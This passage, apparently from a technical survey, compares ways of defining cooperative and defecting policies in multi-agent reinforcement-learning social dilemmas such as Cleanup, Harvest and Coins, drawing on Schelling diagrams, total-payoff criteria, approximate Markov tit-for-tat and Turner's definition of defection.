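| Hughes and colleagues | Harvest | Could not pick apples in sparse areas | Could pick anywhere |
| Hughes and colleagues | Cleanup | Could clean, and received a small group reward | Could not clean |
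| Guo and colleagues | Nine games | Learned from a common reward | Learned from their own reward |
| *OpenSocialJax* | Versions of Cleanup and Harvest | Language model with a cooperator's role in its prompt | Same model with a self-interested role |

The restrictions that Hughes and colleagues imposed guarantee part of a player's behavior, since a player that can't clean must free-ride, but not that the policy has learned restraint. A Harvest player that was never able to pick isolated apples may not have learned to leave them alone, and might take them as soon as the restriction is removed. Wang, Hao and colleagues also pointed out in *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) that changing the environment requires a thorough understanding of it, and that researchers can't always modify the software that runs the game.

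Changing the reward is simpler. Guo and colleagues did the same thing in all nine games of SocialJax and averaged the returns over 30 episodes. Their Cleanup diagram shows greed. Apples grow only if at least three players cooperate, and once enough others do, a player earns more by defecting. Harvest: Open shows fear instead. A player earns more by cooperating if everyone else does, but a single defector severely cuts the others' returns because it tends to take the last apple in a patch.

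*OpenSocialJax* produces both sets without further training. All five players are the language model GPT-6-Luna, with prompts that differ only in the item stating the player's role. The defector is told only to be self-interested and may still clean. Each player receives an individual reward and does not know the others' roles. The diagram for the Cleanup version shows greed without fear. A lone cooperator earns more than a player in a group of only defectors, because apples grow only if someone cleans.

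### Wang's degrees of cooperation

Most of these methods yield two kinds of policy with nothing in between. Wang and colleagues wanted a full range, and they began by changing how much each player cares about the other's reward. Player i learns from a weighted reward:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + a·rⱼ

Here rᵢ is the player's own reward, rⱼ is its partner's, and a is the player's "attitude". The player learns only from its own reward when a is 0, and from the sum of both rewards when a is 1.

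It would be expensive to train a new policy for every attitude, so Wang and colleagues trained one cooperative policy, π_c, and one defecting policy, π_d, and mixed them:

π_w = w·π_c + (1 − w)·π_d

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the policy's cooperation degree. It is used to mix the two policies' probabilities for each action at each step. If the cooperative policy would fire its beam with probability 0.02 in some situation and the defecting policy with probability 0.22, a policy with w = 0.5 fires with probability 0.12. The degrees only rank policies, so a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not twice as cooperative.

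Wang and colleagues tried this in Gathering and in their own game, Apple-Pear, where one player prefers the apple and the other the pear. A player earns 1 point for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 for each step. In Apple-Pear, a single learner controlled both players. Weighting their rewards equally produced the cooperative policies, and weighting them 75 to 25 in one player's favour produced that player's defecting policy. Wang and colleagues avoided a weight of zero because a player whose reward has no weight learns to stay away from the fruit altogether.

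In both games, the pair's total reward rose as both players became more cooperative, and each player could earn more by lowering its own cooperation degree. In Gathering, the cooperation degree mostly affected how the players divided the apples. The pair's total ranged only from about 151 to 157 across all pairings, while a single player's reward ranged from about 36 to 118.

Mixing may work less well in other games. In Cleanup, a policy that averages a full-time cleaner with a full-time apple picker might keep turning back and forth between the river and the orchard and do neither job properly.

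Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect a player's cooperation degree from its play. For Gathering, they collected 4,000 sequences of states at each of four lengths, half from the cooperative policy (labeled 1) and half from the defecting policy (labeled 0). Although the network was trained only on these two policies, its output rose almost linearly with the true cooperation degree of the mixed policies.

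This shows that the two training conditions left recognisable traces in behaviour. But the test was fairly easy, because every intermediate policy was a blend of the two the network had been trained on. Wang and colleagues expect the detector to handle unfamiliar policies too, since it can pick up patterns such as how often a player fires. That should help with an unfamiliar aggressor in Gathering, but it's less clear that it would help with a cooperator that had learned to cooperate differently.

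### Clusters of recorded play

In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues tried to extract cooperative and defecting policies without labelling any play by hand. Their method, GameDistill, starts with two untrained players in a three-by-three version of Coins. Whenever a player receives a reward, the program stores the last three states. A neural network then learns to predict both players' rewards and the coin's colour from each stored sequence.

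In learning to do this, the network represents each sequence as a list of 100 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm sorts these lists into two groups, and the program trains one policy to imitate the moves in each group. To check the result, Badjatiya and colleagues put a red player alone on the grid and had it follow each policy in turn. It picked up 8.4 per cent of the blue coins under one policy and 99.4 per cent under the other.

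The two policies clearly differ, but the method relies on more human judgement than Badjatiya and colleagues imply with the word "automatically". They fixed the number of clusters at two and trained the network to predict the coin's colour, which separates harmful pick-ups from harmless ones in this game. Somebody still had to look at the two policies to decide which was cooperative.

GameDistill would also be hard to apply to Cleanup. It stores only sequences that end in a reward, and cleaning the river earns no reward. The stored sequences would show players picking apples, so neither cluster would represent cleaning.

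### Reasons to trust the training condition

Researchers who label policies by how they were trained don't have to invent a behaviour metric for each game. The distinction between common and individual reward, for example, is the same in all nine SocialJax games. A metric can also miss forms of cooperation that its designer did not foresee. In Wolfpack, training produced two ways of hunting together that nobody had to describe in advance.

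Another advantage is that the policies have learned to play. A hand-written defector might fire its beam constantly and collect few apples, whereas a trained one has had millions of steps to learn when firing raises its return. Its returns should therefore be a better estimate of what a selfish player can gain. Researchers also fix the labels before the test matches begin, so they can't move a cut-off after seeing the payoffs.

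That last safeguard is only partial when the cooperators have learned from a common reward. Their training pushes them towards a high total reward, so we would expect them to earn more together than a group of defectors. The test for greed and fear is more informative, because nothing in the cooperators' training ensures that a defector will do well against them.

### Differences in skill

The method works best if the two training conditions produce equally skilled policies with different aims. They may not, because Leibo and colleagues found that defecting is harder to learn than cooperating in Gathering, and easier in Wolfpack.

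A difference in skill can hide a dilemma. In the worked example above, T was 80 and S was 25. Suppose the defectors had learned to aim badly, so that a defector earns only 55 against a cooperator, who earns 50. If R and P stay at 60 and 40, neither greed nor fear remains, and the game fails the test even though its rules have not changed.

This definition can also make a game look like a social dilemma when it may not be one. Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for taggers and non-taggers, and also for fast and slow players, players with large and small neural networks, and players with high and low discount factors. A diagram can be drawn for any two groups of policies. In Harvest, a slow player leaves apples on the map just as a restrained one does. Fast players might well earn more than slow ones in any group, while a group of only slow players earns more than a group of only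 fast ones. The diagram would then look like that of a social dilemma, even though no player had learned restraint.

Skill may also have affected Guo and colleagues' results for Coins. They list Coins among the games in which a player does better to cooperate when its partner cooperates. This is odd, because a player loses nothing by picking up its partner's coins and gains a point for each. Elsewhere in the paper, they class Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player should do better by defecting against a cooperator. A selfish player could copy the cooperator's route and pick up any extra coins along the way. The trained defectors apparently did worse than that, perhaps because they had learned only against other defectors.

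Small samples make such problems harder to spot. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) tested how much the results of empirical game-theoretic analysis depend on which policies are sampled. In ten trials per game, it discarded half the policies at random and repeated the analysis. The overall statistics changed little, although some results shifted in games with a strongly cyclical structure, like that of rock-paper-scissors. This is reassuring for researchers with many policies. But if each label rests on a single training run, playing more matches will only make the payoff estimates more precise. It can't show whether another run would have produced a different sort of defector.

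### Cleaners in both sets

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tested a seven-player version of Cleanup with 2,000-step episodes, using one training run for cooperators and one for defectors. Every policy started from one that had already learned to clean the river and pick apples while playing alone. The defectors then trained in a group on their own rewards. The cooperators trained under reward exchange, each keeping a share of its reward that Willis and colleagues had estimated to be small enough to make cooperation worthwhile for everyone, between 25 and 29 per cent. A player that keeps 25 per cent passes 12.5 per cent to each of the other six, so it still values its own apples twice as much as any other player's.

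Willis and colleagues ran 225 episodes with each possible number of cooperators. They report that cooperators and defectors both tended to clean the river. The main difference was that cooperators typically started when pollution was lower.

Recordings from another part of the study give an example. After a group had trained on individual rewards, three players cleaned at the start of the episode, left for the orchard when apples appeared, and came back only once pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After the group had trained with reward exchange, one of these players cleaned full-time. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of the others' rewards.

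The Schelling diagram still met the conditions for a social dilemma, though another game in the study, Externality Mushrooms, did not. The group's total jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two, because pollution falls only when at least two players clean at once. So the labels marked a difference that affected payoffs, even though a "defector" here was a player that cleaned late, not one that refused to clean. A count of tiles cleaned might have missed this difference.

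In the same study's Harvest game, the labels were closer to their usual meanings. The defectors typically took the last apple in a patch, and the cooperators were more restrained.

The Cleanup defectors of Guo and colleagues also learned from their own rewards, but they cleaned very little and their return was zero. Differences between the two versions of the game may explain some of the contrast. Another likely reason is that Willis and colleagues started with players that could already clean, and these kept cleaning for selfish reasons whenever the apples ran out. The players of Guo and colleagues may never have discovered that cleaning brings apples, in which case they failed to clean because they lacked the skill, not because they were trying to live off others' work.

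## A policy is cooperative if it maximises the total payoff

Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation by the players' total payoff. Whether a policy counts as cooperative does not depend on how it was learned, how many shots it fires or how many tiles it cleans. If a group of Cleanup players leaves the river dirty and no apples grow, they are not cooperating, whether they are selfish or have never learned to clean.

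### The highest joint return

For two players, a pair of policies is cooperative from a starting state s if no other pair gives a higher value of

V¹(s, π₁, π₂) + V²(s, π₁, π₂)

Here V¹ and V² are the players' returns when player 1 follows π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Lerer and Peysakhovich call a game a social dilemma if none of its cooperative pairs is an equilibrium. That is, for every cooperative pair, at least one player can earn more by changing only its own policy.

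Lerer and Peysakhovich use the payoffs to determine the cooperative set, whereas under the 2017 definition of Leibo and colleagues, researchers choose the set themselves and then check the payoffs. The two definitions also classify some games differently. In the Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, and a player who switches to defection drops from 4 points to 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, so the game is not a social dilemma under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition, although it satisfies all four of the 2017 inequalities.

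This criterion defines only the cooperative policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich obtain their defecting policies separately, by training each player only on its own reward. In Coins, a player that stands still all game keeps the pair's total payoff below the maximum, so its policy isn't cooperative. It also differs from their defecting policies, which pick up every coin they can.

### Interchangeable cooperators

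Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable. If two pairs of policies are both cooperative, player 1's policy from one pair and player 2's policy from the other must also form a cooperative pair. Every cooperative pair must also divide the total payoff in the same way. Coins fits these conditions well. To cooperate, each player only has to collect coins of its own colour, so cooperative policies from separate training runs can play together. The coins' colours are random, so both players earn about the same.

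Cleanup may not fit this definition. Suppose two players earn the most when one cleans full-time and the other picks apples full-time. There are two cooperative pairs of policies, one for each way of assigning the jobs. If both players follow a picker's policy, nobody cleans and the apples stop growing. If both follow a cleaner's policy, nobody collects any apples. In either case, each player follows a policy from a cooperative pair, but together they earn little or nothing. The players also prefer different pairs, because the picker gets all the apples.

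Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that without exchangeability, players have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem, because they must settle how to cooperate and how to split the gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave the coordination problem open and expect the answer to often depend on context.

### The partner's running debit

Lerer and Peysakhovich used their definition to build an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Ordinary tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A Markov game has no move labelled "defect" to copy, so the agent needs another way to detect defection.

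Before any match, the agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. Training on its own rewards produces the defecting policy, and training on the sum of both players' rewards produces the cooperative one. It starts each match with the cooperative policy and monitors its partner as follows:

1. If the partner's action is the one that the cooperative policy would take in its place, the debit for that step is zero.
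2. If the action differs, the agent simulates many continuations of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative action. After that, both simulated players follow the cooperative policies.
3. The debit is the partner's average reward in the first half of the simulations minus its average reward in the second half.
4. The agent adds the debit to a running total and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
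5. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent resets it to zero, follows the defecting policy for k steps, and then returns to cooperation.

The agent chooses k, the number of steps to punish for, so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is set above 1. Suppose the partner has built up a debit of 4 points and α is 2, so it must lose more than 8 points. If mutual defection leaves the partner half a point per step worse off than cooperation, 17 steps are enough. The agent then resumes cooperation whatever the partner did in the meantime, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat resumes it only after the partner has cooperated.

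Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that this works under idealised conditions. The agent must know all the values exactly, defecting must be the partner's best response to punishment, and mutual cooperation must be worth sufficiently more to the partner than mutual defection in every state. Under these conditions, the partner does best by cooperating for as long as the agent does, even if the partner knows exactly how the agent works. Real agents only have estimates of the values, so they may punish a partner by mistake. A higher threshold makes such mistakes less likely, but it also lets the partner gain more from defecting before the agent responds.

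The debit differs from the total payoff because it counts what the partner gains relative to a baseline, the cooperative pair, and ignores what the agent loses. In Coins, taking the agent's coin adds about one point to the partner's debit, although the agent loses two. A partner would build up no debit if it harmed the agent without gaining anything, or if it stood still, even though standing still would keep the pair's total well below the maximum. The agent can therefore keep cooperating with a partner that fails the definition used to build the agent's own cooperative policy.

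### The Coins tournament

In 2018 Lerer and Peysakhovich reported a tournament between four strategies, with 1,000 games of Coins for each pairing. One strategy always followed the cooperative policy, another always followed the defecting policy, and a third was approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The fourth, a grim strategy, cooperated until its partner took any action other than the predicted one, and then defected for the rest of the game.

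They compared the strategies on three scores. The first is a strategy's average return against a copy of itself. The other two use S₁(X, Y) and S₂(X, Y), the average returns of players 1 and 2 when player 1 uses strategy X and player 2 uses strategy Y. C is the pure cooperator and D is the pure defector.

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

Incentive(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

Safety is X's payoff against a defector minus a defector's payoff against another defector. A large negative value means that defectors can exploit X. The incentive score is a partner's payoff from always cooperating with X minus its payoff from always defecting, so a positive value means that the partner does better by cooperating.

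| Strategy | Return against its own copy | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Pure defector | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat did almost as well with a copy of itself as two pure cooperators did together. Its partner earned 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so its incentive score was 33. It lost some points to defectors because it returned to cooperation after every punishment.

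The grim strategy was almost indistinguishable from defection. Against a copy of itself it scored 2, the same as a pair of defectors. Against a pure cooperator it scored 109 and the cooperator scored −56, the same scores as when a pure defector played a cooperator. That pair's total was 53, compared with 136 for two cooperators.

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the same test in a version of the video game Pong, where a player who scores gains one point and the opponent loses two. The total is highest if nobody scores, and the cooperatively trained players learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Two cooperators averaged −1 each, two tit-for-tat agents −2, and two grim players −7, which was again the same as two defectors.

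### Harmless differences in action

The grim strategy failed because many different actions can lead to the same result, and a grim player that expects one particular step treats any other as defection. In Coins, a player can reach a coin three squares to the right and two squares up by ten different routes, all five steps long. When the board is empty, a new coin takes about ten steps on average to appear, and where the players move until then makes little difference.

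Such a mistake is almost certain in a long game. A cooperator that took the expected action 99 per cent of the time would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 500 steps without a mismatch. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat would also detect the mismatch, but in its simulations the partner would collect about as many coins either way, so the debit would be close to zero.

The tournament doesn't fully isolate this effect, because approximate Markov tit-for-tat also forgives its partner after a fixed time, while the grim strategy never does. A strategy that reacted to unexpected actions but forgave them might have scored between 2 and 63. It would still have spent much of the game punishing partners that had done nothing wrong, so judging by value probably explains much of the advantage.

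Estimating the debit by simulation requires heavy computation during play. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a neural network to estimate it without simulations. This needed an extra round of training that included selfish and random behaviour, because cooperative players never take each other's coins and so give no examples of what happens when someone does.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

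An agent can compute the debit only if it sees its partner's actions and can predict their effects. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) drop both requirements in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*. Their agent decides whether to cooperate using only its own past rewards, and they show that good strategies of this kind exist in a large class of games.

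In Coins, a pure cooperator averaged 68 points with another cooperator and −56 with a defector. These results suggest that a falling score is good evidence of exploitation for a player that keeps cooperating, even if it never sees who took its coins. A player that monitors its own score would also respond to a partner that harmed it for no gain, which the debit does not detect.

However, an agent that looks only at its rewards cannot tell why they are low. In Cleanup, apples could be scarce because the partner refuses to clean, because it is trying to clean but doing it badly, or because waste has built up unusually fast. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that relying purely on consequences has limits, and argue that agents also need to understand the intentions behind an action.

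### Totals that match team training

Taken literally, the total-payoff definition excludes any pair of policies that falls even slightly short of the highest possible total. In a game as complicated as Harvest, researchers don't usually know what that total is. Willis and colleagues instead treat cooperation as a matter of degree, and count a group's policies as fully cooperative if the group earns as much as one trained on a shared "team reward".

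They use this standard to measure how strongly a game tempts players to defect. If each of n players keeps a share s of its return under reward exchange, player i's return changes from Rᵢ to:

R′ᵢ = s·Rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] · (sum of the other players' returns)

Players care only about their own returns when s is 1 and weigh everyone's returns equally when s is 1/n, which amounts to a team reward. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that players can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. The higher it is, the less they need to share to make cooperation preferable.

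In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if s is below 0.75. Facing a defector, it gets 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate under the same condition. The self-interest level of this game is therefore 0.75.

*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) uses a related measure. It adds α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff and finds the smallest α that makes an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. If S is zero and T is greater than R, this α is (T − R)/(2R − T), which equals 0.5 in the same Prisoner's Dilemma. A player then weights its own payoff by 1.5 and its partner's by 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio as when it keeps three quarters.

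The measures differ in the Stag Hunt described above. Its selfishness level is zero, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Its self-interest level is two thirds, because players must share a third of their returns before cooperating with a defector becomes worthwhile. Roesch and colleagues also propose a version for two-player Markov games, which takes the highest level in any state where the players face a dilemma. They found it too complex to compute for Cleanup and Harvest and set α to 100 by hand. With this value, another player's apple counts 99 per cent as much as one's own, which is almost a team reward.

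### Estimates for Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level of two seven-player games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, from five independent training runs per game. They began with a single player and added others one at a time, with each player learning only from its own rewards. They then lowered s in stages, training further at each stage, to see when groups that had learned to act selfishly would change their behaviour. The table gives the group's average total return at the values of s where that return changed most.

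| Share kept (s) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Clean Up | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

The self-interest level of each game is estimated as the largest share whose total was not statistically worse than the best total measured. It is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At a share of 0.29, a player still values its own apple two and a half times as much as anyone else's, so players in both games reach good totals well before they become impartial.

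The Commons Harvest estimate is based on a large jump, from 295 to 540. The Clean Up estimate is less secure. Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if its p-value, the probability of seeing so large a shortfall by chance, was below 0.1. At a share of 0.29, the p-value was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the total at that share would not have counted as worse, and the Clean Up estimate would have matched the one for Commons Harvest.

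The estimates also depend on where training starts. Willis and colleagues also began training with policies that had only played alone, and these learned to cooperate even when players kept a slightly larger share of their payoffs than the estimated level. The self-interest level is therefore best read as the share at which even groups with selfish habits learn to cooperate, though other groups may need less sharing.

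Guo and colleagues provide a partial check on the estimates of Willis and colleagues. They set the weight a player gave another's reward at a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the weight it gave its own. In Clean Up, a half gave the best return. With seven players, that is equivalent to each keeping 25 per cent of its own reward, in line with the estimate of Willis and colleagues. But in Harvest: Open, a half gave a return of only 283, compared with 420 under a common reward. Willis and colleagues had needed less sharing than that in their Harvest game, perhaps because their players had first learned to harvest alone.

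Matching a team-trained group is also a weaker requirement than earning the maximum. By the end of training in Commons Harvest, every player was in effect learning from a team reward, yet the group earned less than a single player had earned alone on the same map. Willis and colleagues note that everyone would have been better off if one player had followed the earlier solo policy while the other six stayed idle in a corner. A group that earns far less than it could can therefore be fully cooperative by their standard, but it isn't cooperative under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition.

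A team reward doesn't always give the best total either, as the Clean Up results of Guo and colleagues showed. Willis and colleagues compare each total with the best one they measured, whichever share produced it. That is a better benchmark than the team-reward total, but it still depends on the quality of the training.

### Unequal shares

The total payoff also does not measure how rewards are divided among the players. When six players idle in a corner while one harvests, the idle players receive a share of the apples with a team reward and nothing without one, but the total is the same either way.

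Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object to maximising the sum of the players' returns. They compare it to a rule that would have a healthy person give a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They propose maximising proportional fairness instead, which is the sum of the logarithms of the returns. This is equivalent to maximising the product of the returns. Suppose one pair of policies gives returns of 9 and 1, and another gives 4 and 4. The first pair has the higher sum (10 against 8), but the second is better under proportional fairness because it has the higher product (16 against 9).

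Proportional fairness works only when every return is positive. The full-time cleaner that Willis and colleagues observed picked no apples, so without reward exchange its return would be zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the group would get the worst possible score however many apples the others collected.

### Points on different scales

Adding returns together also assumes that one player's point is worth the same as another's. Suppose we multiply all of the red player's rewards in Coins by four. Red now gets 4 points for any coin and loses 8 when blue takes a red one. This doesn't change which policies are best for red, since all its rewards are scaled equally, but it does change which policies maximise the total. When blue picks up a blue coin, the total rises by 1. When red picks it up, red gains 4 and blue loses 2, so the total rises by 2. A red player that takes every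 coin now counts as cooperative, while a blue player that collects its own coins keeps the total below its maximum.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists this sensitivity to scale as a property of the utilitarian sum, which assumes that payoffs can be compared between players. Proportional fairness avoids this part of the problem, since multiplying one player's returns by a constant does not change which policies have the highest product. Some conditions for a social dilemma avoid it too. Demir and colleagues, for example, require each player to earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, which does not involve comparing payoffs between players.

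In games that researchers design, the assumption is usually harmless, because an apple is worth one point to every player. It is harder to defend when players want different things or keep their rewards private. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that can see what happens to others but not what rewards they receive, so they use their own rewards to estimate how the others are doing. The method recovers the benefits of knowing the true rewards in some settings but not others. The tests include groups whose members value the same things differently. An agent that guesses wrongly about what others value could maximise its estimate of the total payoff while lowering the actual total.

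### One player's part in a joint result

The total payoff depends on every player's policy, so the definition applies most naturally to a whole group. An apple picker that never cleans may form a cooperative pair with a partner that cleans full-time, but two such pickers soon run out of apples. Exchangeability allows Lerer and Peysakhovich to call a single player's policy cooperative without specifying its partner's policy. In games where exchangeability fails, the partner's policy must be specified too.

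Willis and colleagues connect the total to individual players through their definition of a social dilemma, which requires the group's total to rise whenever one player switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others are doing. Their third game, Externality Mushrooms, failed this demanding condition. Its players choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward others as well. The total was highest when one of the five players defected, so the last player to switch to cooperation would have lowered it.

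### Choosing another objective

Lerer and Peysakhovich anticipated some of these objections. They defend the sum as a natural choice for the symmetric games they study, but accept that people also care about inequality and social norms. They say designers can train the cooperative policy on another objective where that is more suitable and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

This reply works for the agent, which can use any objective that its designers can write down. It doesn't settle which policies are cooperative, because the label now depends on the objective. Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when two agents have different objectives, using a version of Coins with two kinds of coin. Players can collect a shared coin only by landing on it together, and one player always benefits more from it. A private coin is available only to the player of its colour. The total payoff is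 highest if both players always take the shared coins, but under an objective that also penalises inequality, the less favoured player can sometimes take a private coin.

Both agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result under either objective). Two agents that maximised the total payoff scored 0.82, and two that also penalised inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent played which role. The roles probably matter because only the less favoured player has a reason to take private coins. When that player cared about inequality, its partner treated taking private coins as defection and punished it, although both agents had impartial objectives.

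Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a list of acceptable objectives. Before punishing a partner, these agents check whether it is following another objective on the list, and if so they may switch objectives themselves. When an agent that accepted both objectives replaced the inequality-averse agent in the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69. Replacing the total-maximising agent instead raised it to 0.91. The drawback is that an agent that accepts both objectives will end up following whichever one is held by a partner that won't switch.

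## A policy defects if it gains at others' expense

A low total payoff for the group does not show which player is responsible. To judge a single player, researchers can hold the others' policies fixed and ask what changes when that player acts differently. In *What counts as defection?*, Alex Turner (2020) calls an action a defection if it benefits the player and harms the group. Eccles and colleagues measure niceness only by an action's effect on another player's return.

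### Personal gain with a social loss

Turner's definition needs a baseline profile s, which gives each player a strategy, and a set of weights, which determine how much each player's payoff counts. The weights can't be negative. Player i's action a is a defection against the baseline if it meets two conditions:

- Personal gain: Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)
- Social loss: Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

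Here Pⱼ is player j's payoff, wⱼ is that player's weight, and s₋ᵢ means that everyone except player i keeps to the baseline.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, suppose mutual cooperation is the baseline and both players are weighted equally. A player who switches to D gets 4 points instead of 3, but the total falls from 6 to 4, so the switch is a defection. If T were 8, the same switch would raise the total to 8, so it would not be a defection, even though the partner would still drop from 3 points to 0.

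Turner defines cooperation as keeping to a profile despite an opportunity to defect from it. Two players who both play D in the original game are therefore not cooperating, because neither could gain by switching, but they are not defecting from mutual D either.

Turner knew of no earlier formal definition. An encyclopedia entry titled *Defection* comes close, describing an action that can raise an individual's payoff but leads to a socially inefficient outcome. It formalises this with inequalities between R, S, T and P, so it applies only when the moves are already labelled. Turner's conditions apply to any action in a finite game, given the baseline and the weights. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) places similar conditions on the game itself. In its "strict" social dilemmas, defecting is always the better choice for each player, and every defection lowers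 social welfare. The Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, but Chicken and Stag Hunt are only "partial" dilemmas.

### Where defection is impossible

Turner lists four cases in which an action can't be a defection. The proofs are short, because one of the two conditions always fails.

- In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff. An action that raises the actor's payoff raises everyone's, so the weighted sum cannot fall.
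- In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same number. With equal weights, the weighted sum never changes, so there is no social loss.
- In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, so there is no personal gain.
- A Pareto improvement leaves no player worse off. Since no payoff falls and no weight is negative, the weighted sum cannot fall.

Equal weights matter in the constant-sum case because, with unequal weights, a player can defect by taking points from someone whose points count for more. Joel Leibo, lead author of the 2017 definition, told Turner that the results for common-payoff and constant-sum games formalise the proverb "all's fair in love and war".

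The result for Nash equilibria limits which baselines are useful. In the version of Cleanup used by Guo and colleagues, apples grow only if at least three players cooperate. If nobody cleans, a player who starts cleaning alone gains nothing, so a group of free-riders may be in equilibrium. None of them is defecting if the baseline is their own behaviour. A researcher can label them as defectors only by comparing them with a profile in which some players clean the river.

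### Doubts about a partner

The baseline can also include uncertainty about what the partner will do. Suppose in a Stag Hunt, hunting hare always gives a player 2, while hunting stag gives 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. In the baseline, the player hunts stag, and the partner does so with probability p.

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the player expects 4p from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare, so switching to hare benefits the player when p is below 1/2. The pair's expected total is 2 + 6p if the player hunts stag and 4 − 2p if the player hunts hare, so switching reduces the total when p is above 1/4. Hunting hare is therefore a defection only when p is between 1/4 and 1/2.

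Turner later suggested that people often disagree about who has defected because they hold different beliefs. One hunter may think everyone agreed to hunt stag while another doubts it, so they compare the same act with different baselines.

### Baselines for Gathering and Coins

Turner proposes applying the definition to Gathering by choosing a profile in which nobody fires the beam, then using the payoff-matrix method of Leibo and colleagues to find policies that defect from it. A whole policy takes the place of a single action, and average returns take the place of payoffs:

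1. Choose a baseline policy for each player and a weight for each player's return.
2. Play many episodes with the baseline policies and record the average returns.
3. Give one player the policy under test, keep the others' policies fixed, and play again.
4. Label the tested policy as defecting if that player's return has risen and the weighted sum has fallen.

In the Coins tournament of Lerer and Peysakhovich, replacing one of two cooperators with a defector raised that player's return from 68 to 109 but cut the pair's total from 136 to 53. If the two players' returns are weighted equally, the replacement policy clearly defects.

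Turner acknowledges that the baseline is still a free parameter, but considers this better than a qualitative metric. Changing the baseline can change whether a policy counts as defecting. Suppose the baseline in Coins is two players who stand still, so both score 0. One player then switches to collecting every coin, half of which are in its partner's colour. It gains one point per coin, and its partner loses two points for each coin in the partner's colour, so the total stays at 0. The policy therefore does not count as defecting here, though it did when the baseline was two cooperators.

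In Gathering, the weights may be just as important. Suppose two cooperators share 157 points equally, while a defector gets 118 to a cooperator's 36, in line with the rewards that Wang and colleagues measured. The defector gains 39.5 points and its partner loses 42.5, so this is a defection if both players' points are weighted equally. Weighting the defector's points 8 per cent more heavily would remove the social loss. Gathering is so close to a constant-sum game that a label based on the total depends on a small difference, which a researcher would have to measure precisely.

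### Disputes over the weights

Several commenters on Turner's post objected to the weighted sum. One pointed out that people's gains are hard to compare. If someone takes milk from an absent neighbour and leaves potatoes in return, whether this is a fair trade or a theft depends on how much milk a potato is worth. A market price could settle this, but two people alone on an island don't have one. A related objection was that people who choose the weights can excuse their own behaviour by insisting that their gains matter more.

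Turner agreed that comparing payoffs is a strong assumption, but replied that the definition only describes what counts as defection under a given weighting, not which weights are fair. For experiments like those of Leibo and colleagues, Turner suggested making sure the players have identical reward functions.

As with the total payoff, this doesn't help when players want different things. Two researchers can then apply the definition correctly and give the same policy opposite labels. The same problem arises for whole games in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, where even the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer counts as a social dilemma under one alternative measure of social welfare.

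Another objection was that the definition doesn't separate hard bargaining from wasteful harm. The commenter gave the example of two people who repeatedly played an unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. This was probably the Flood-Dresher experiment, which lasted 100 rounds. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
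|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

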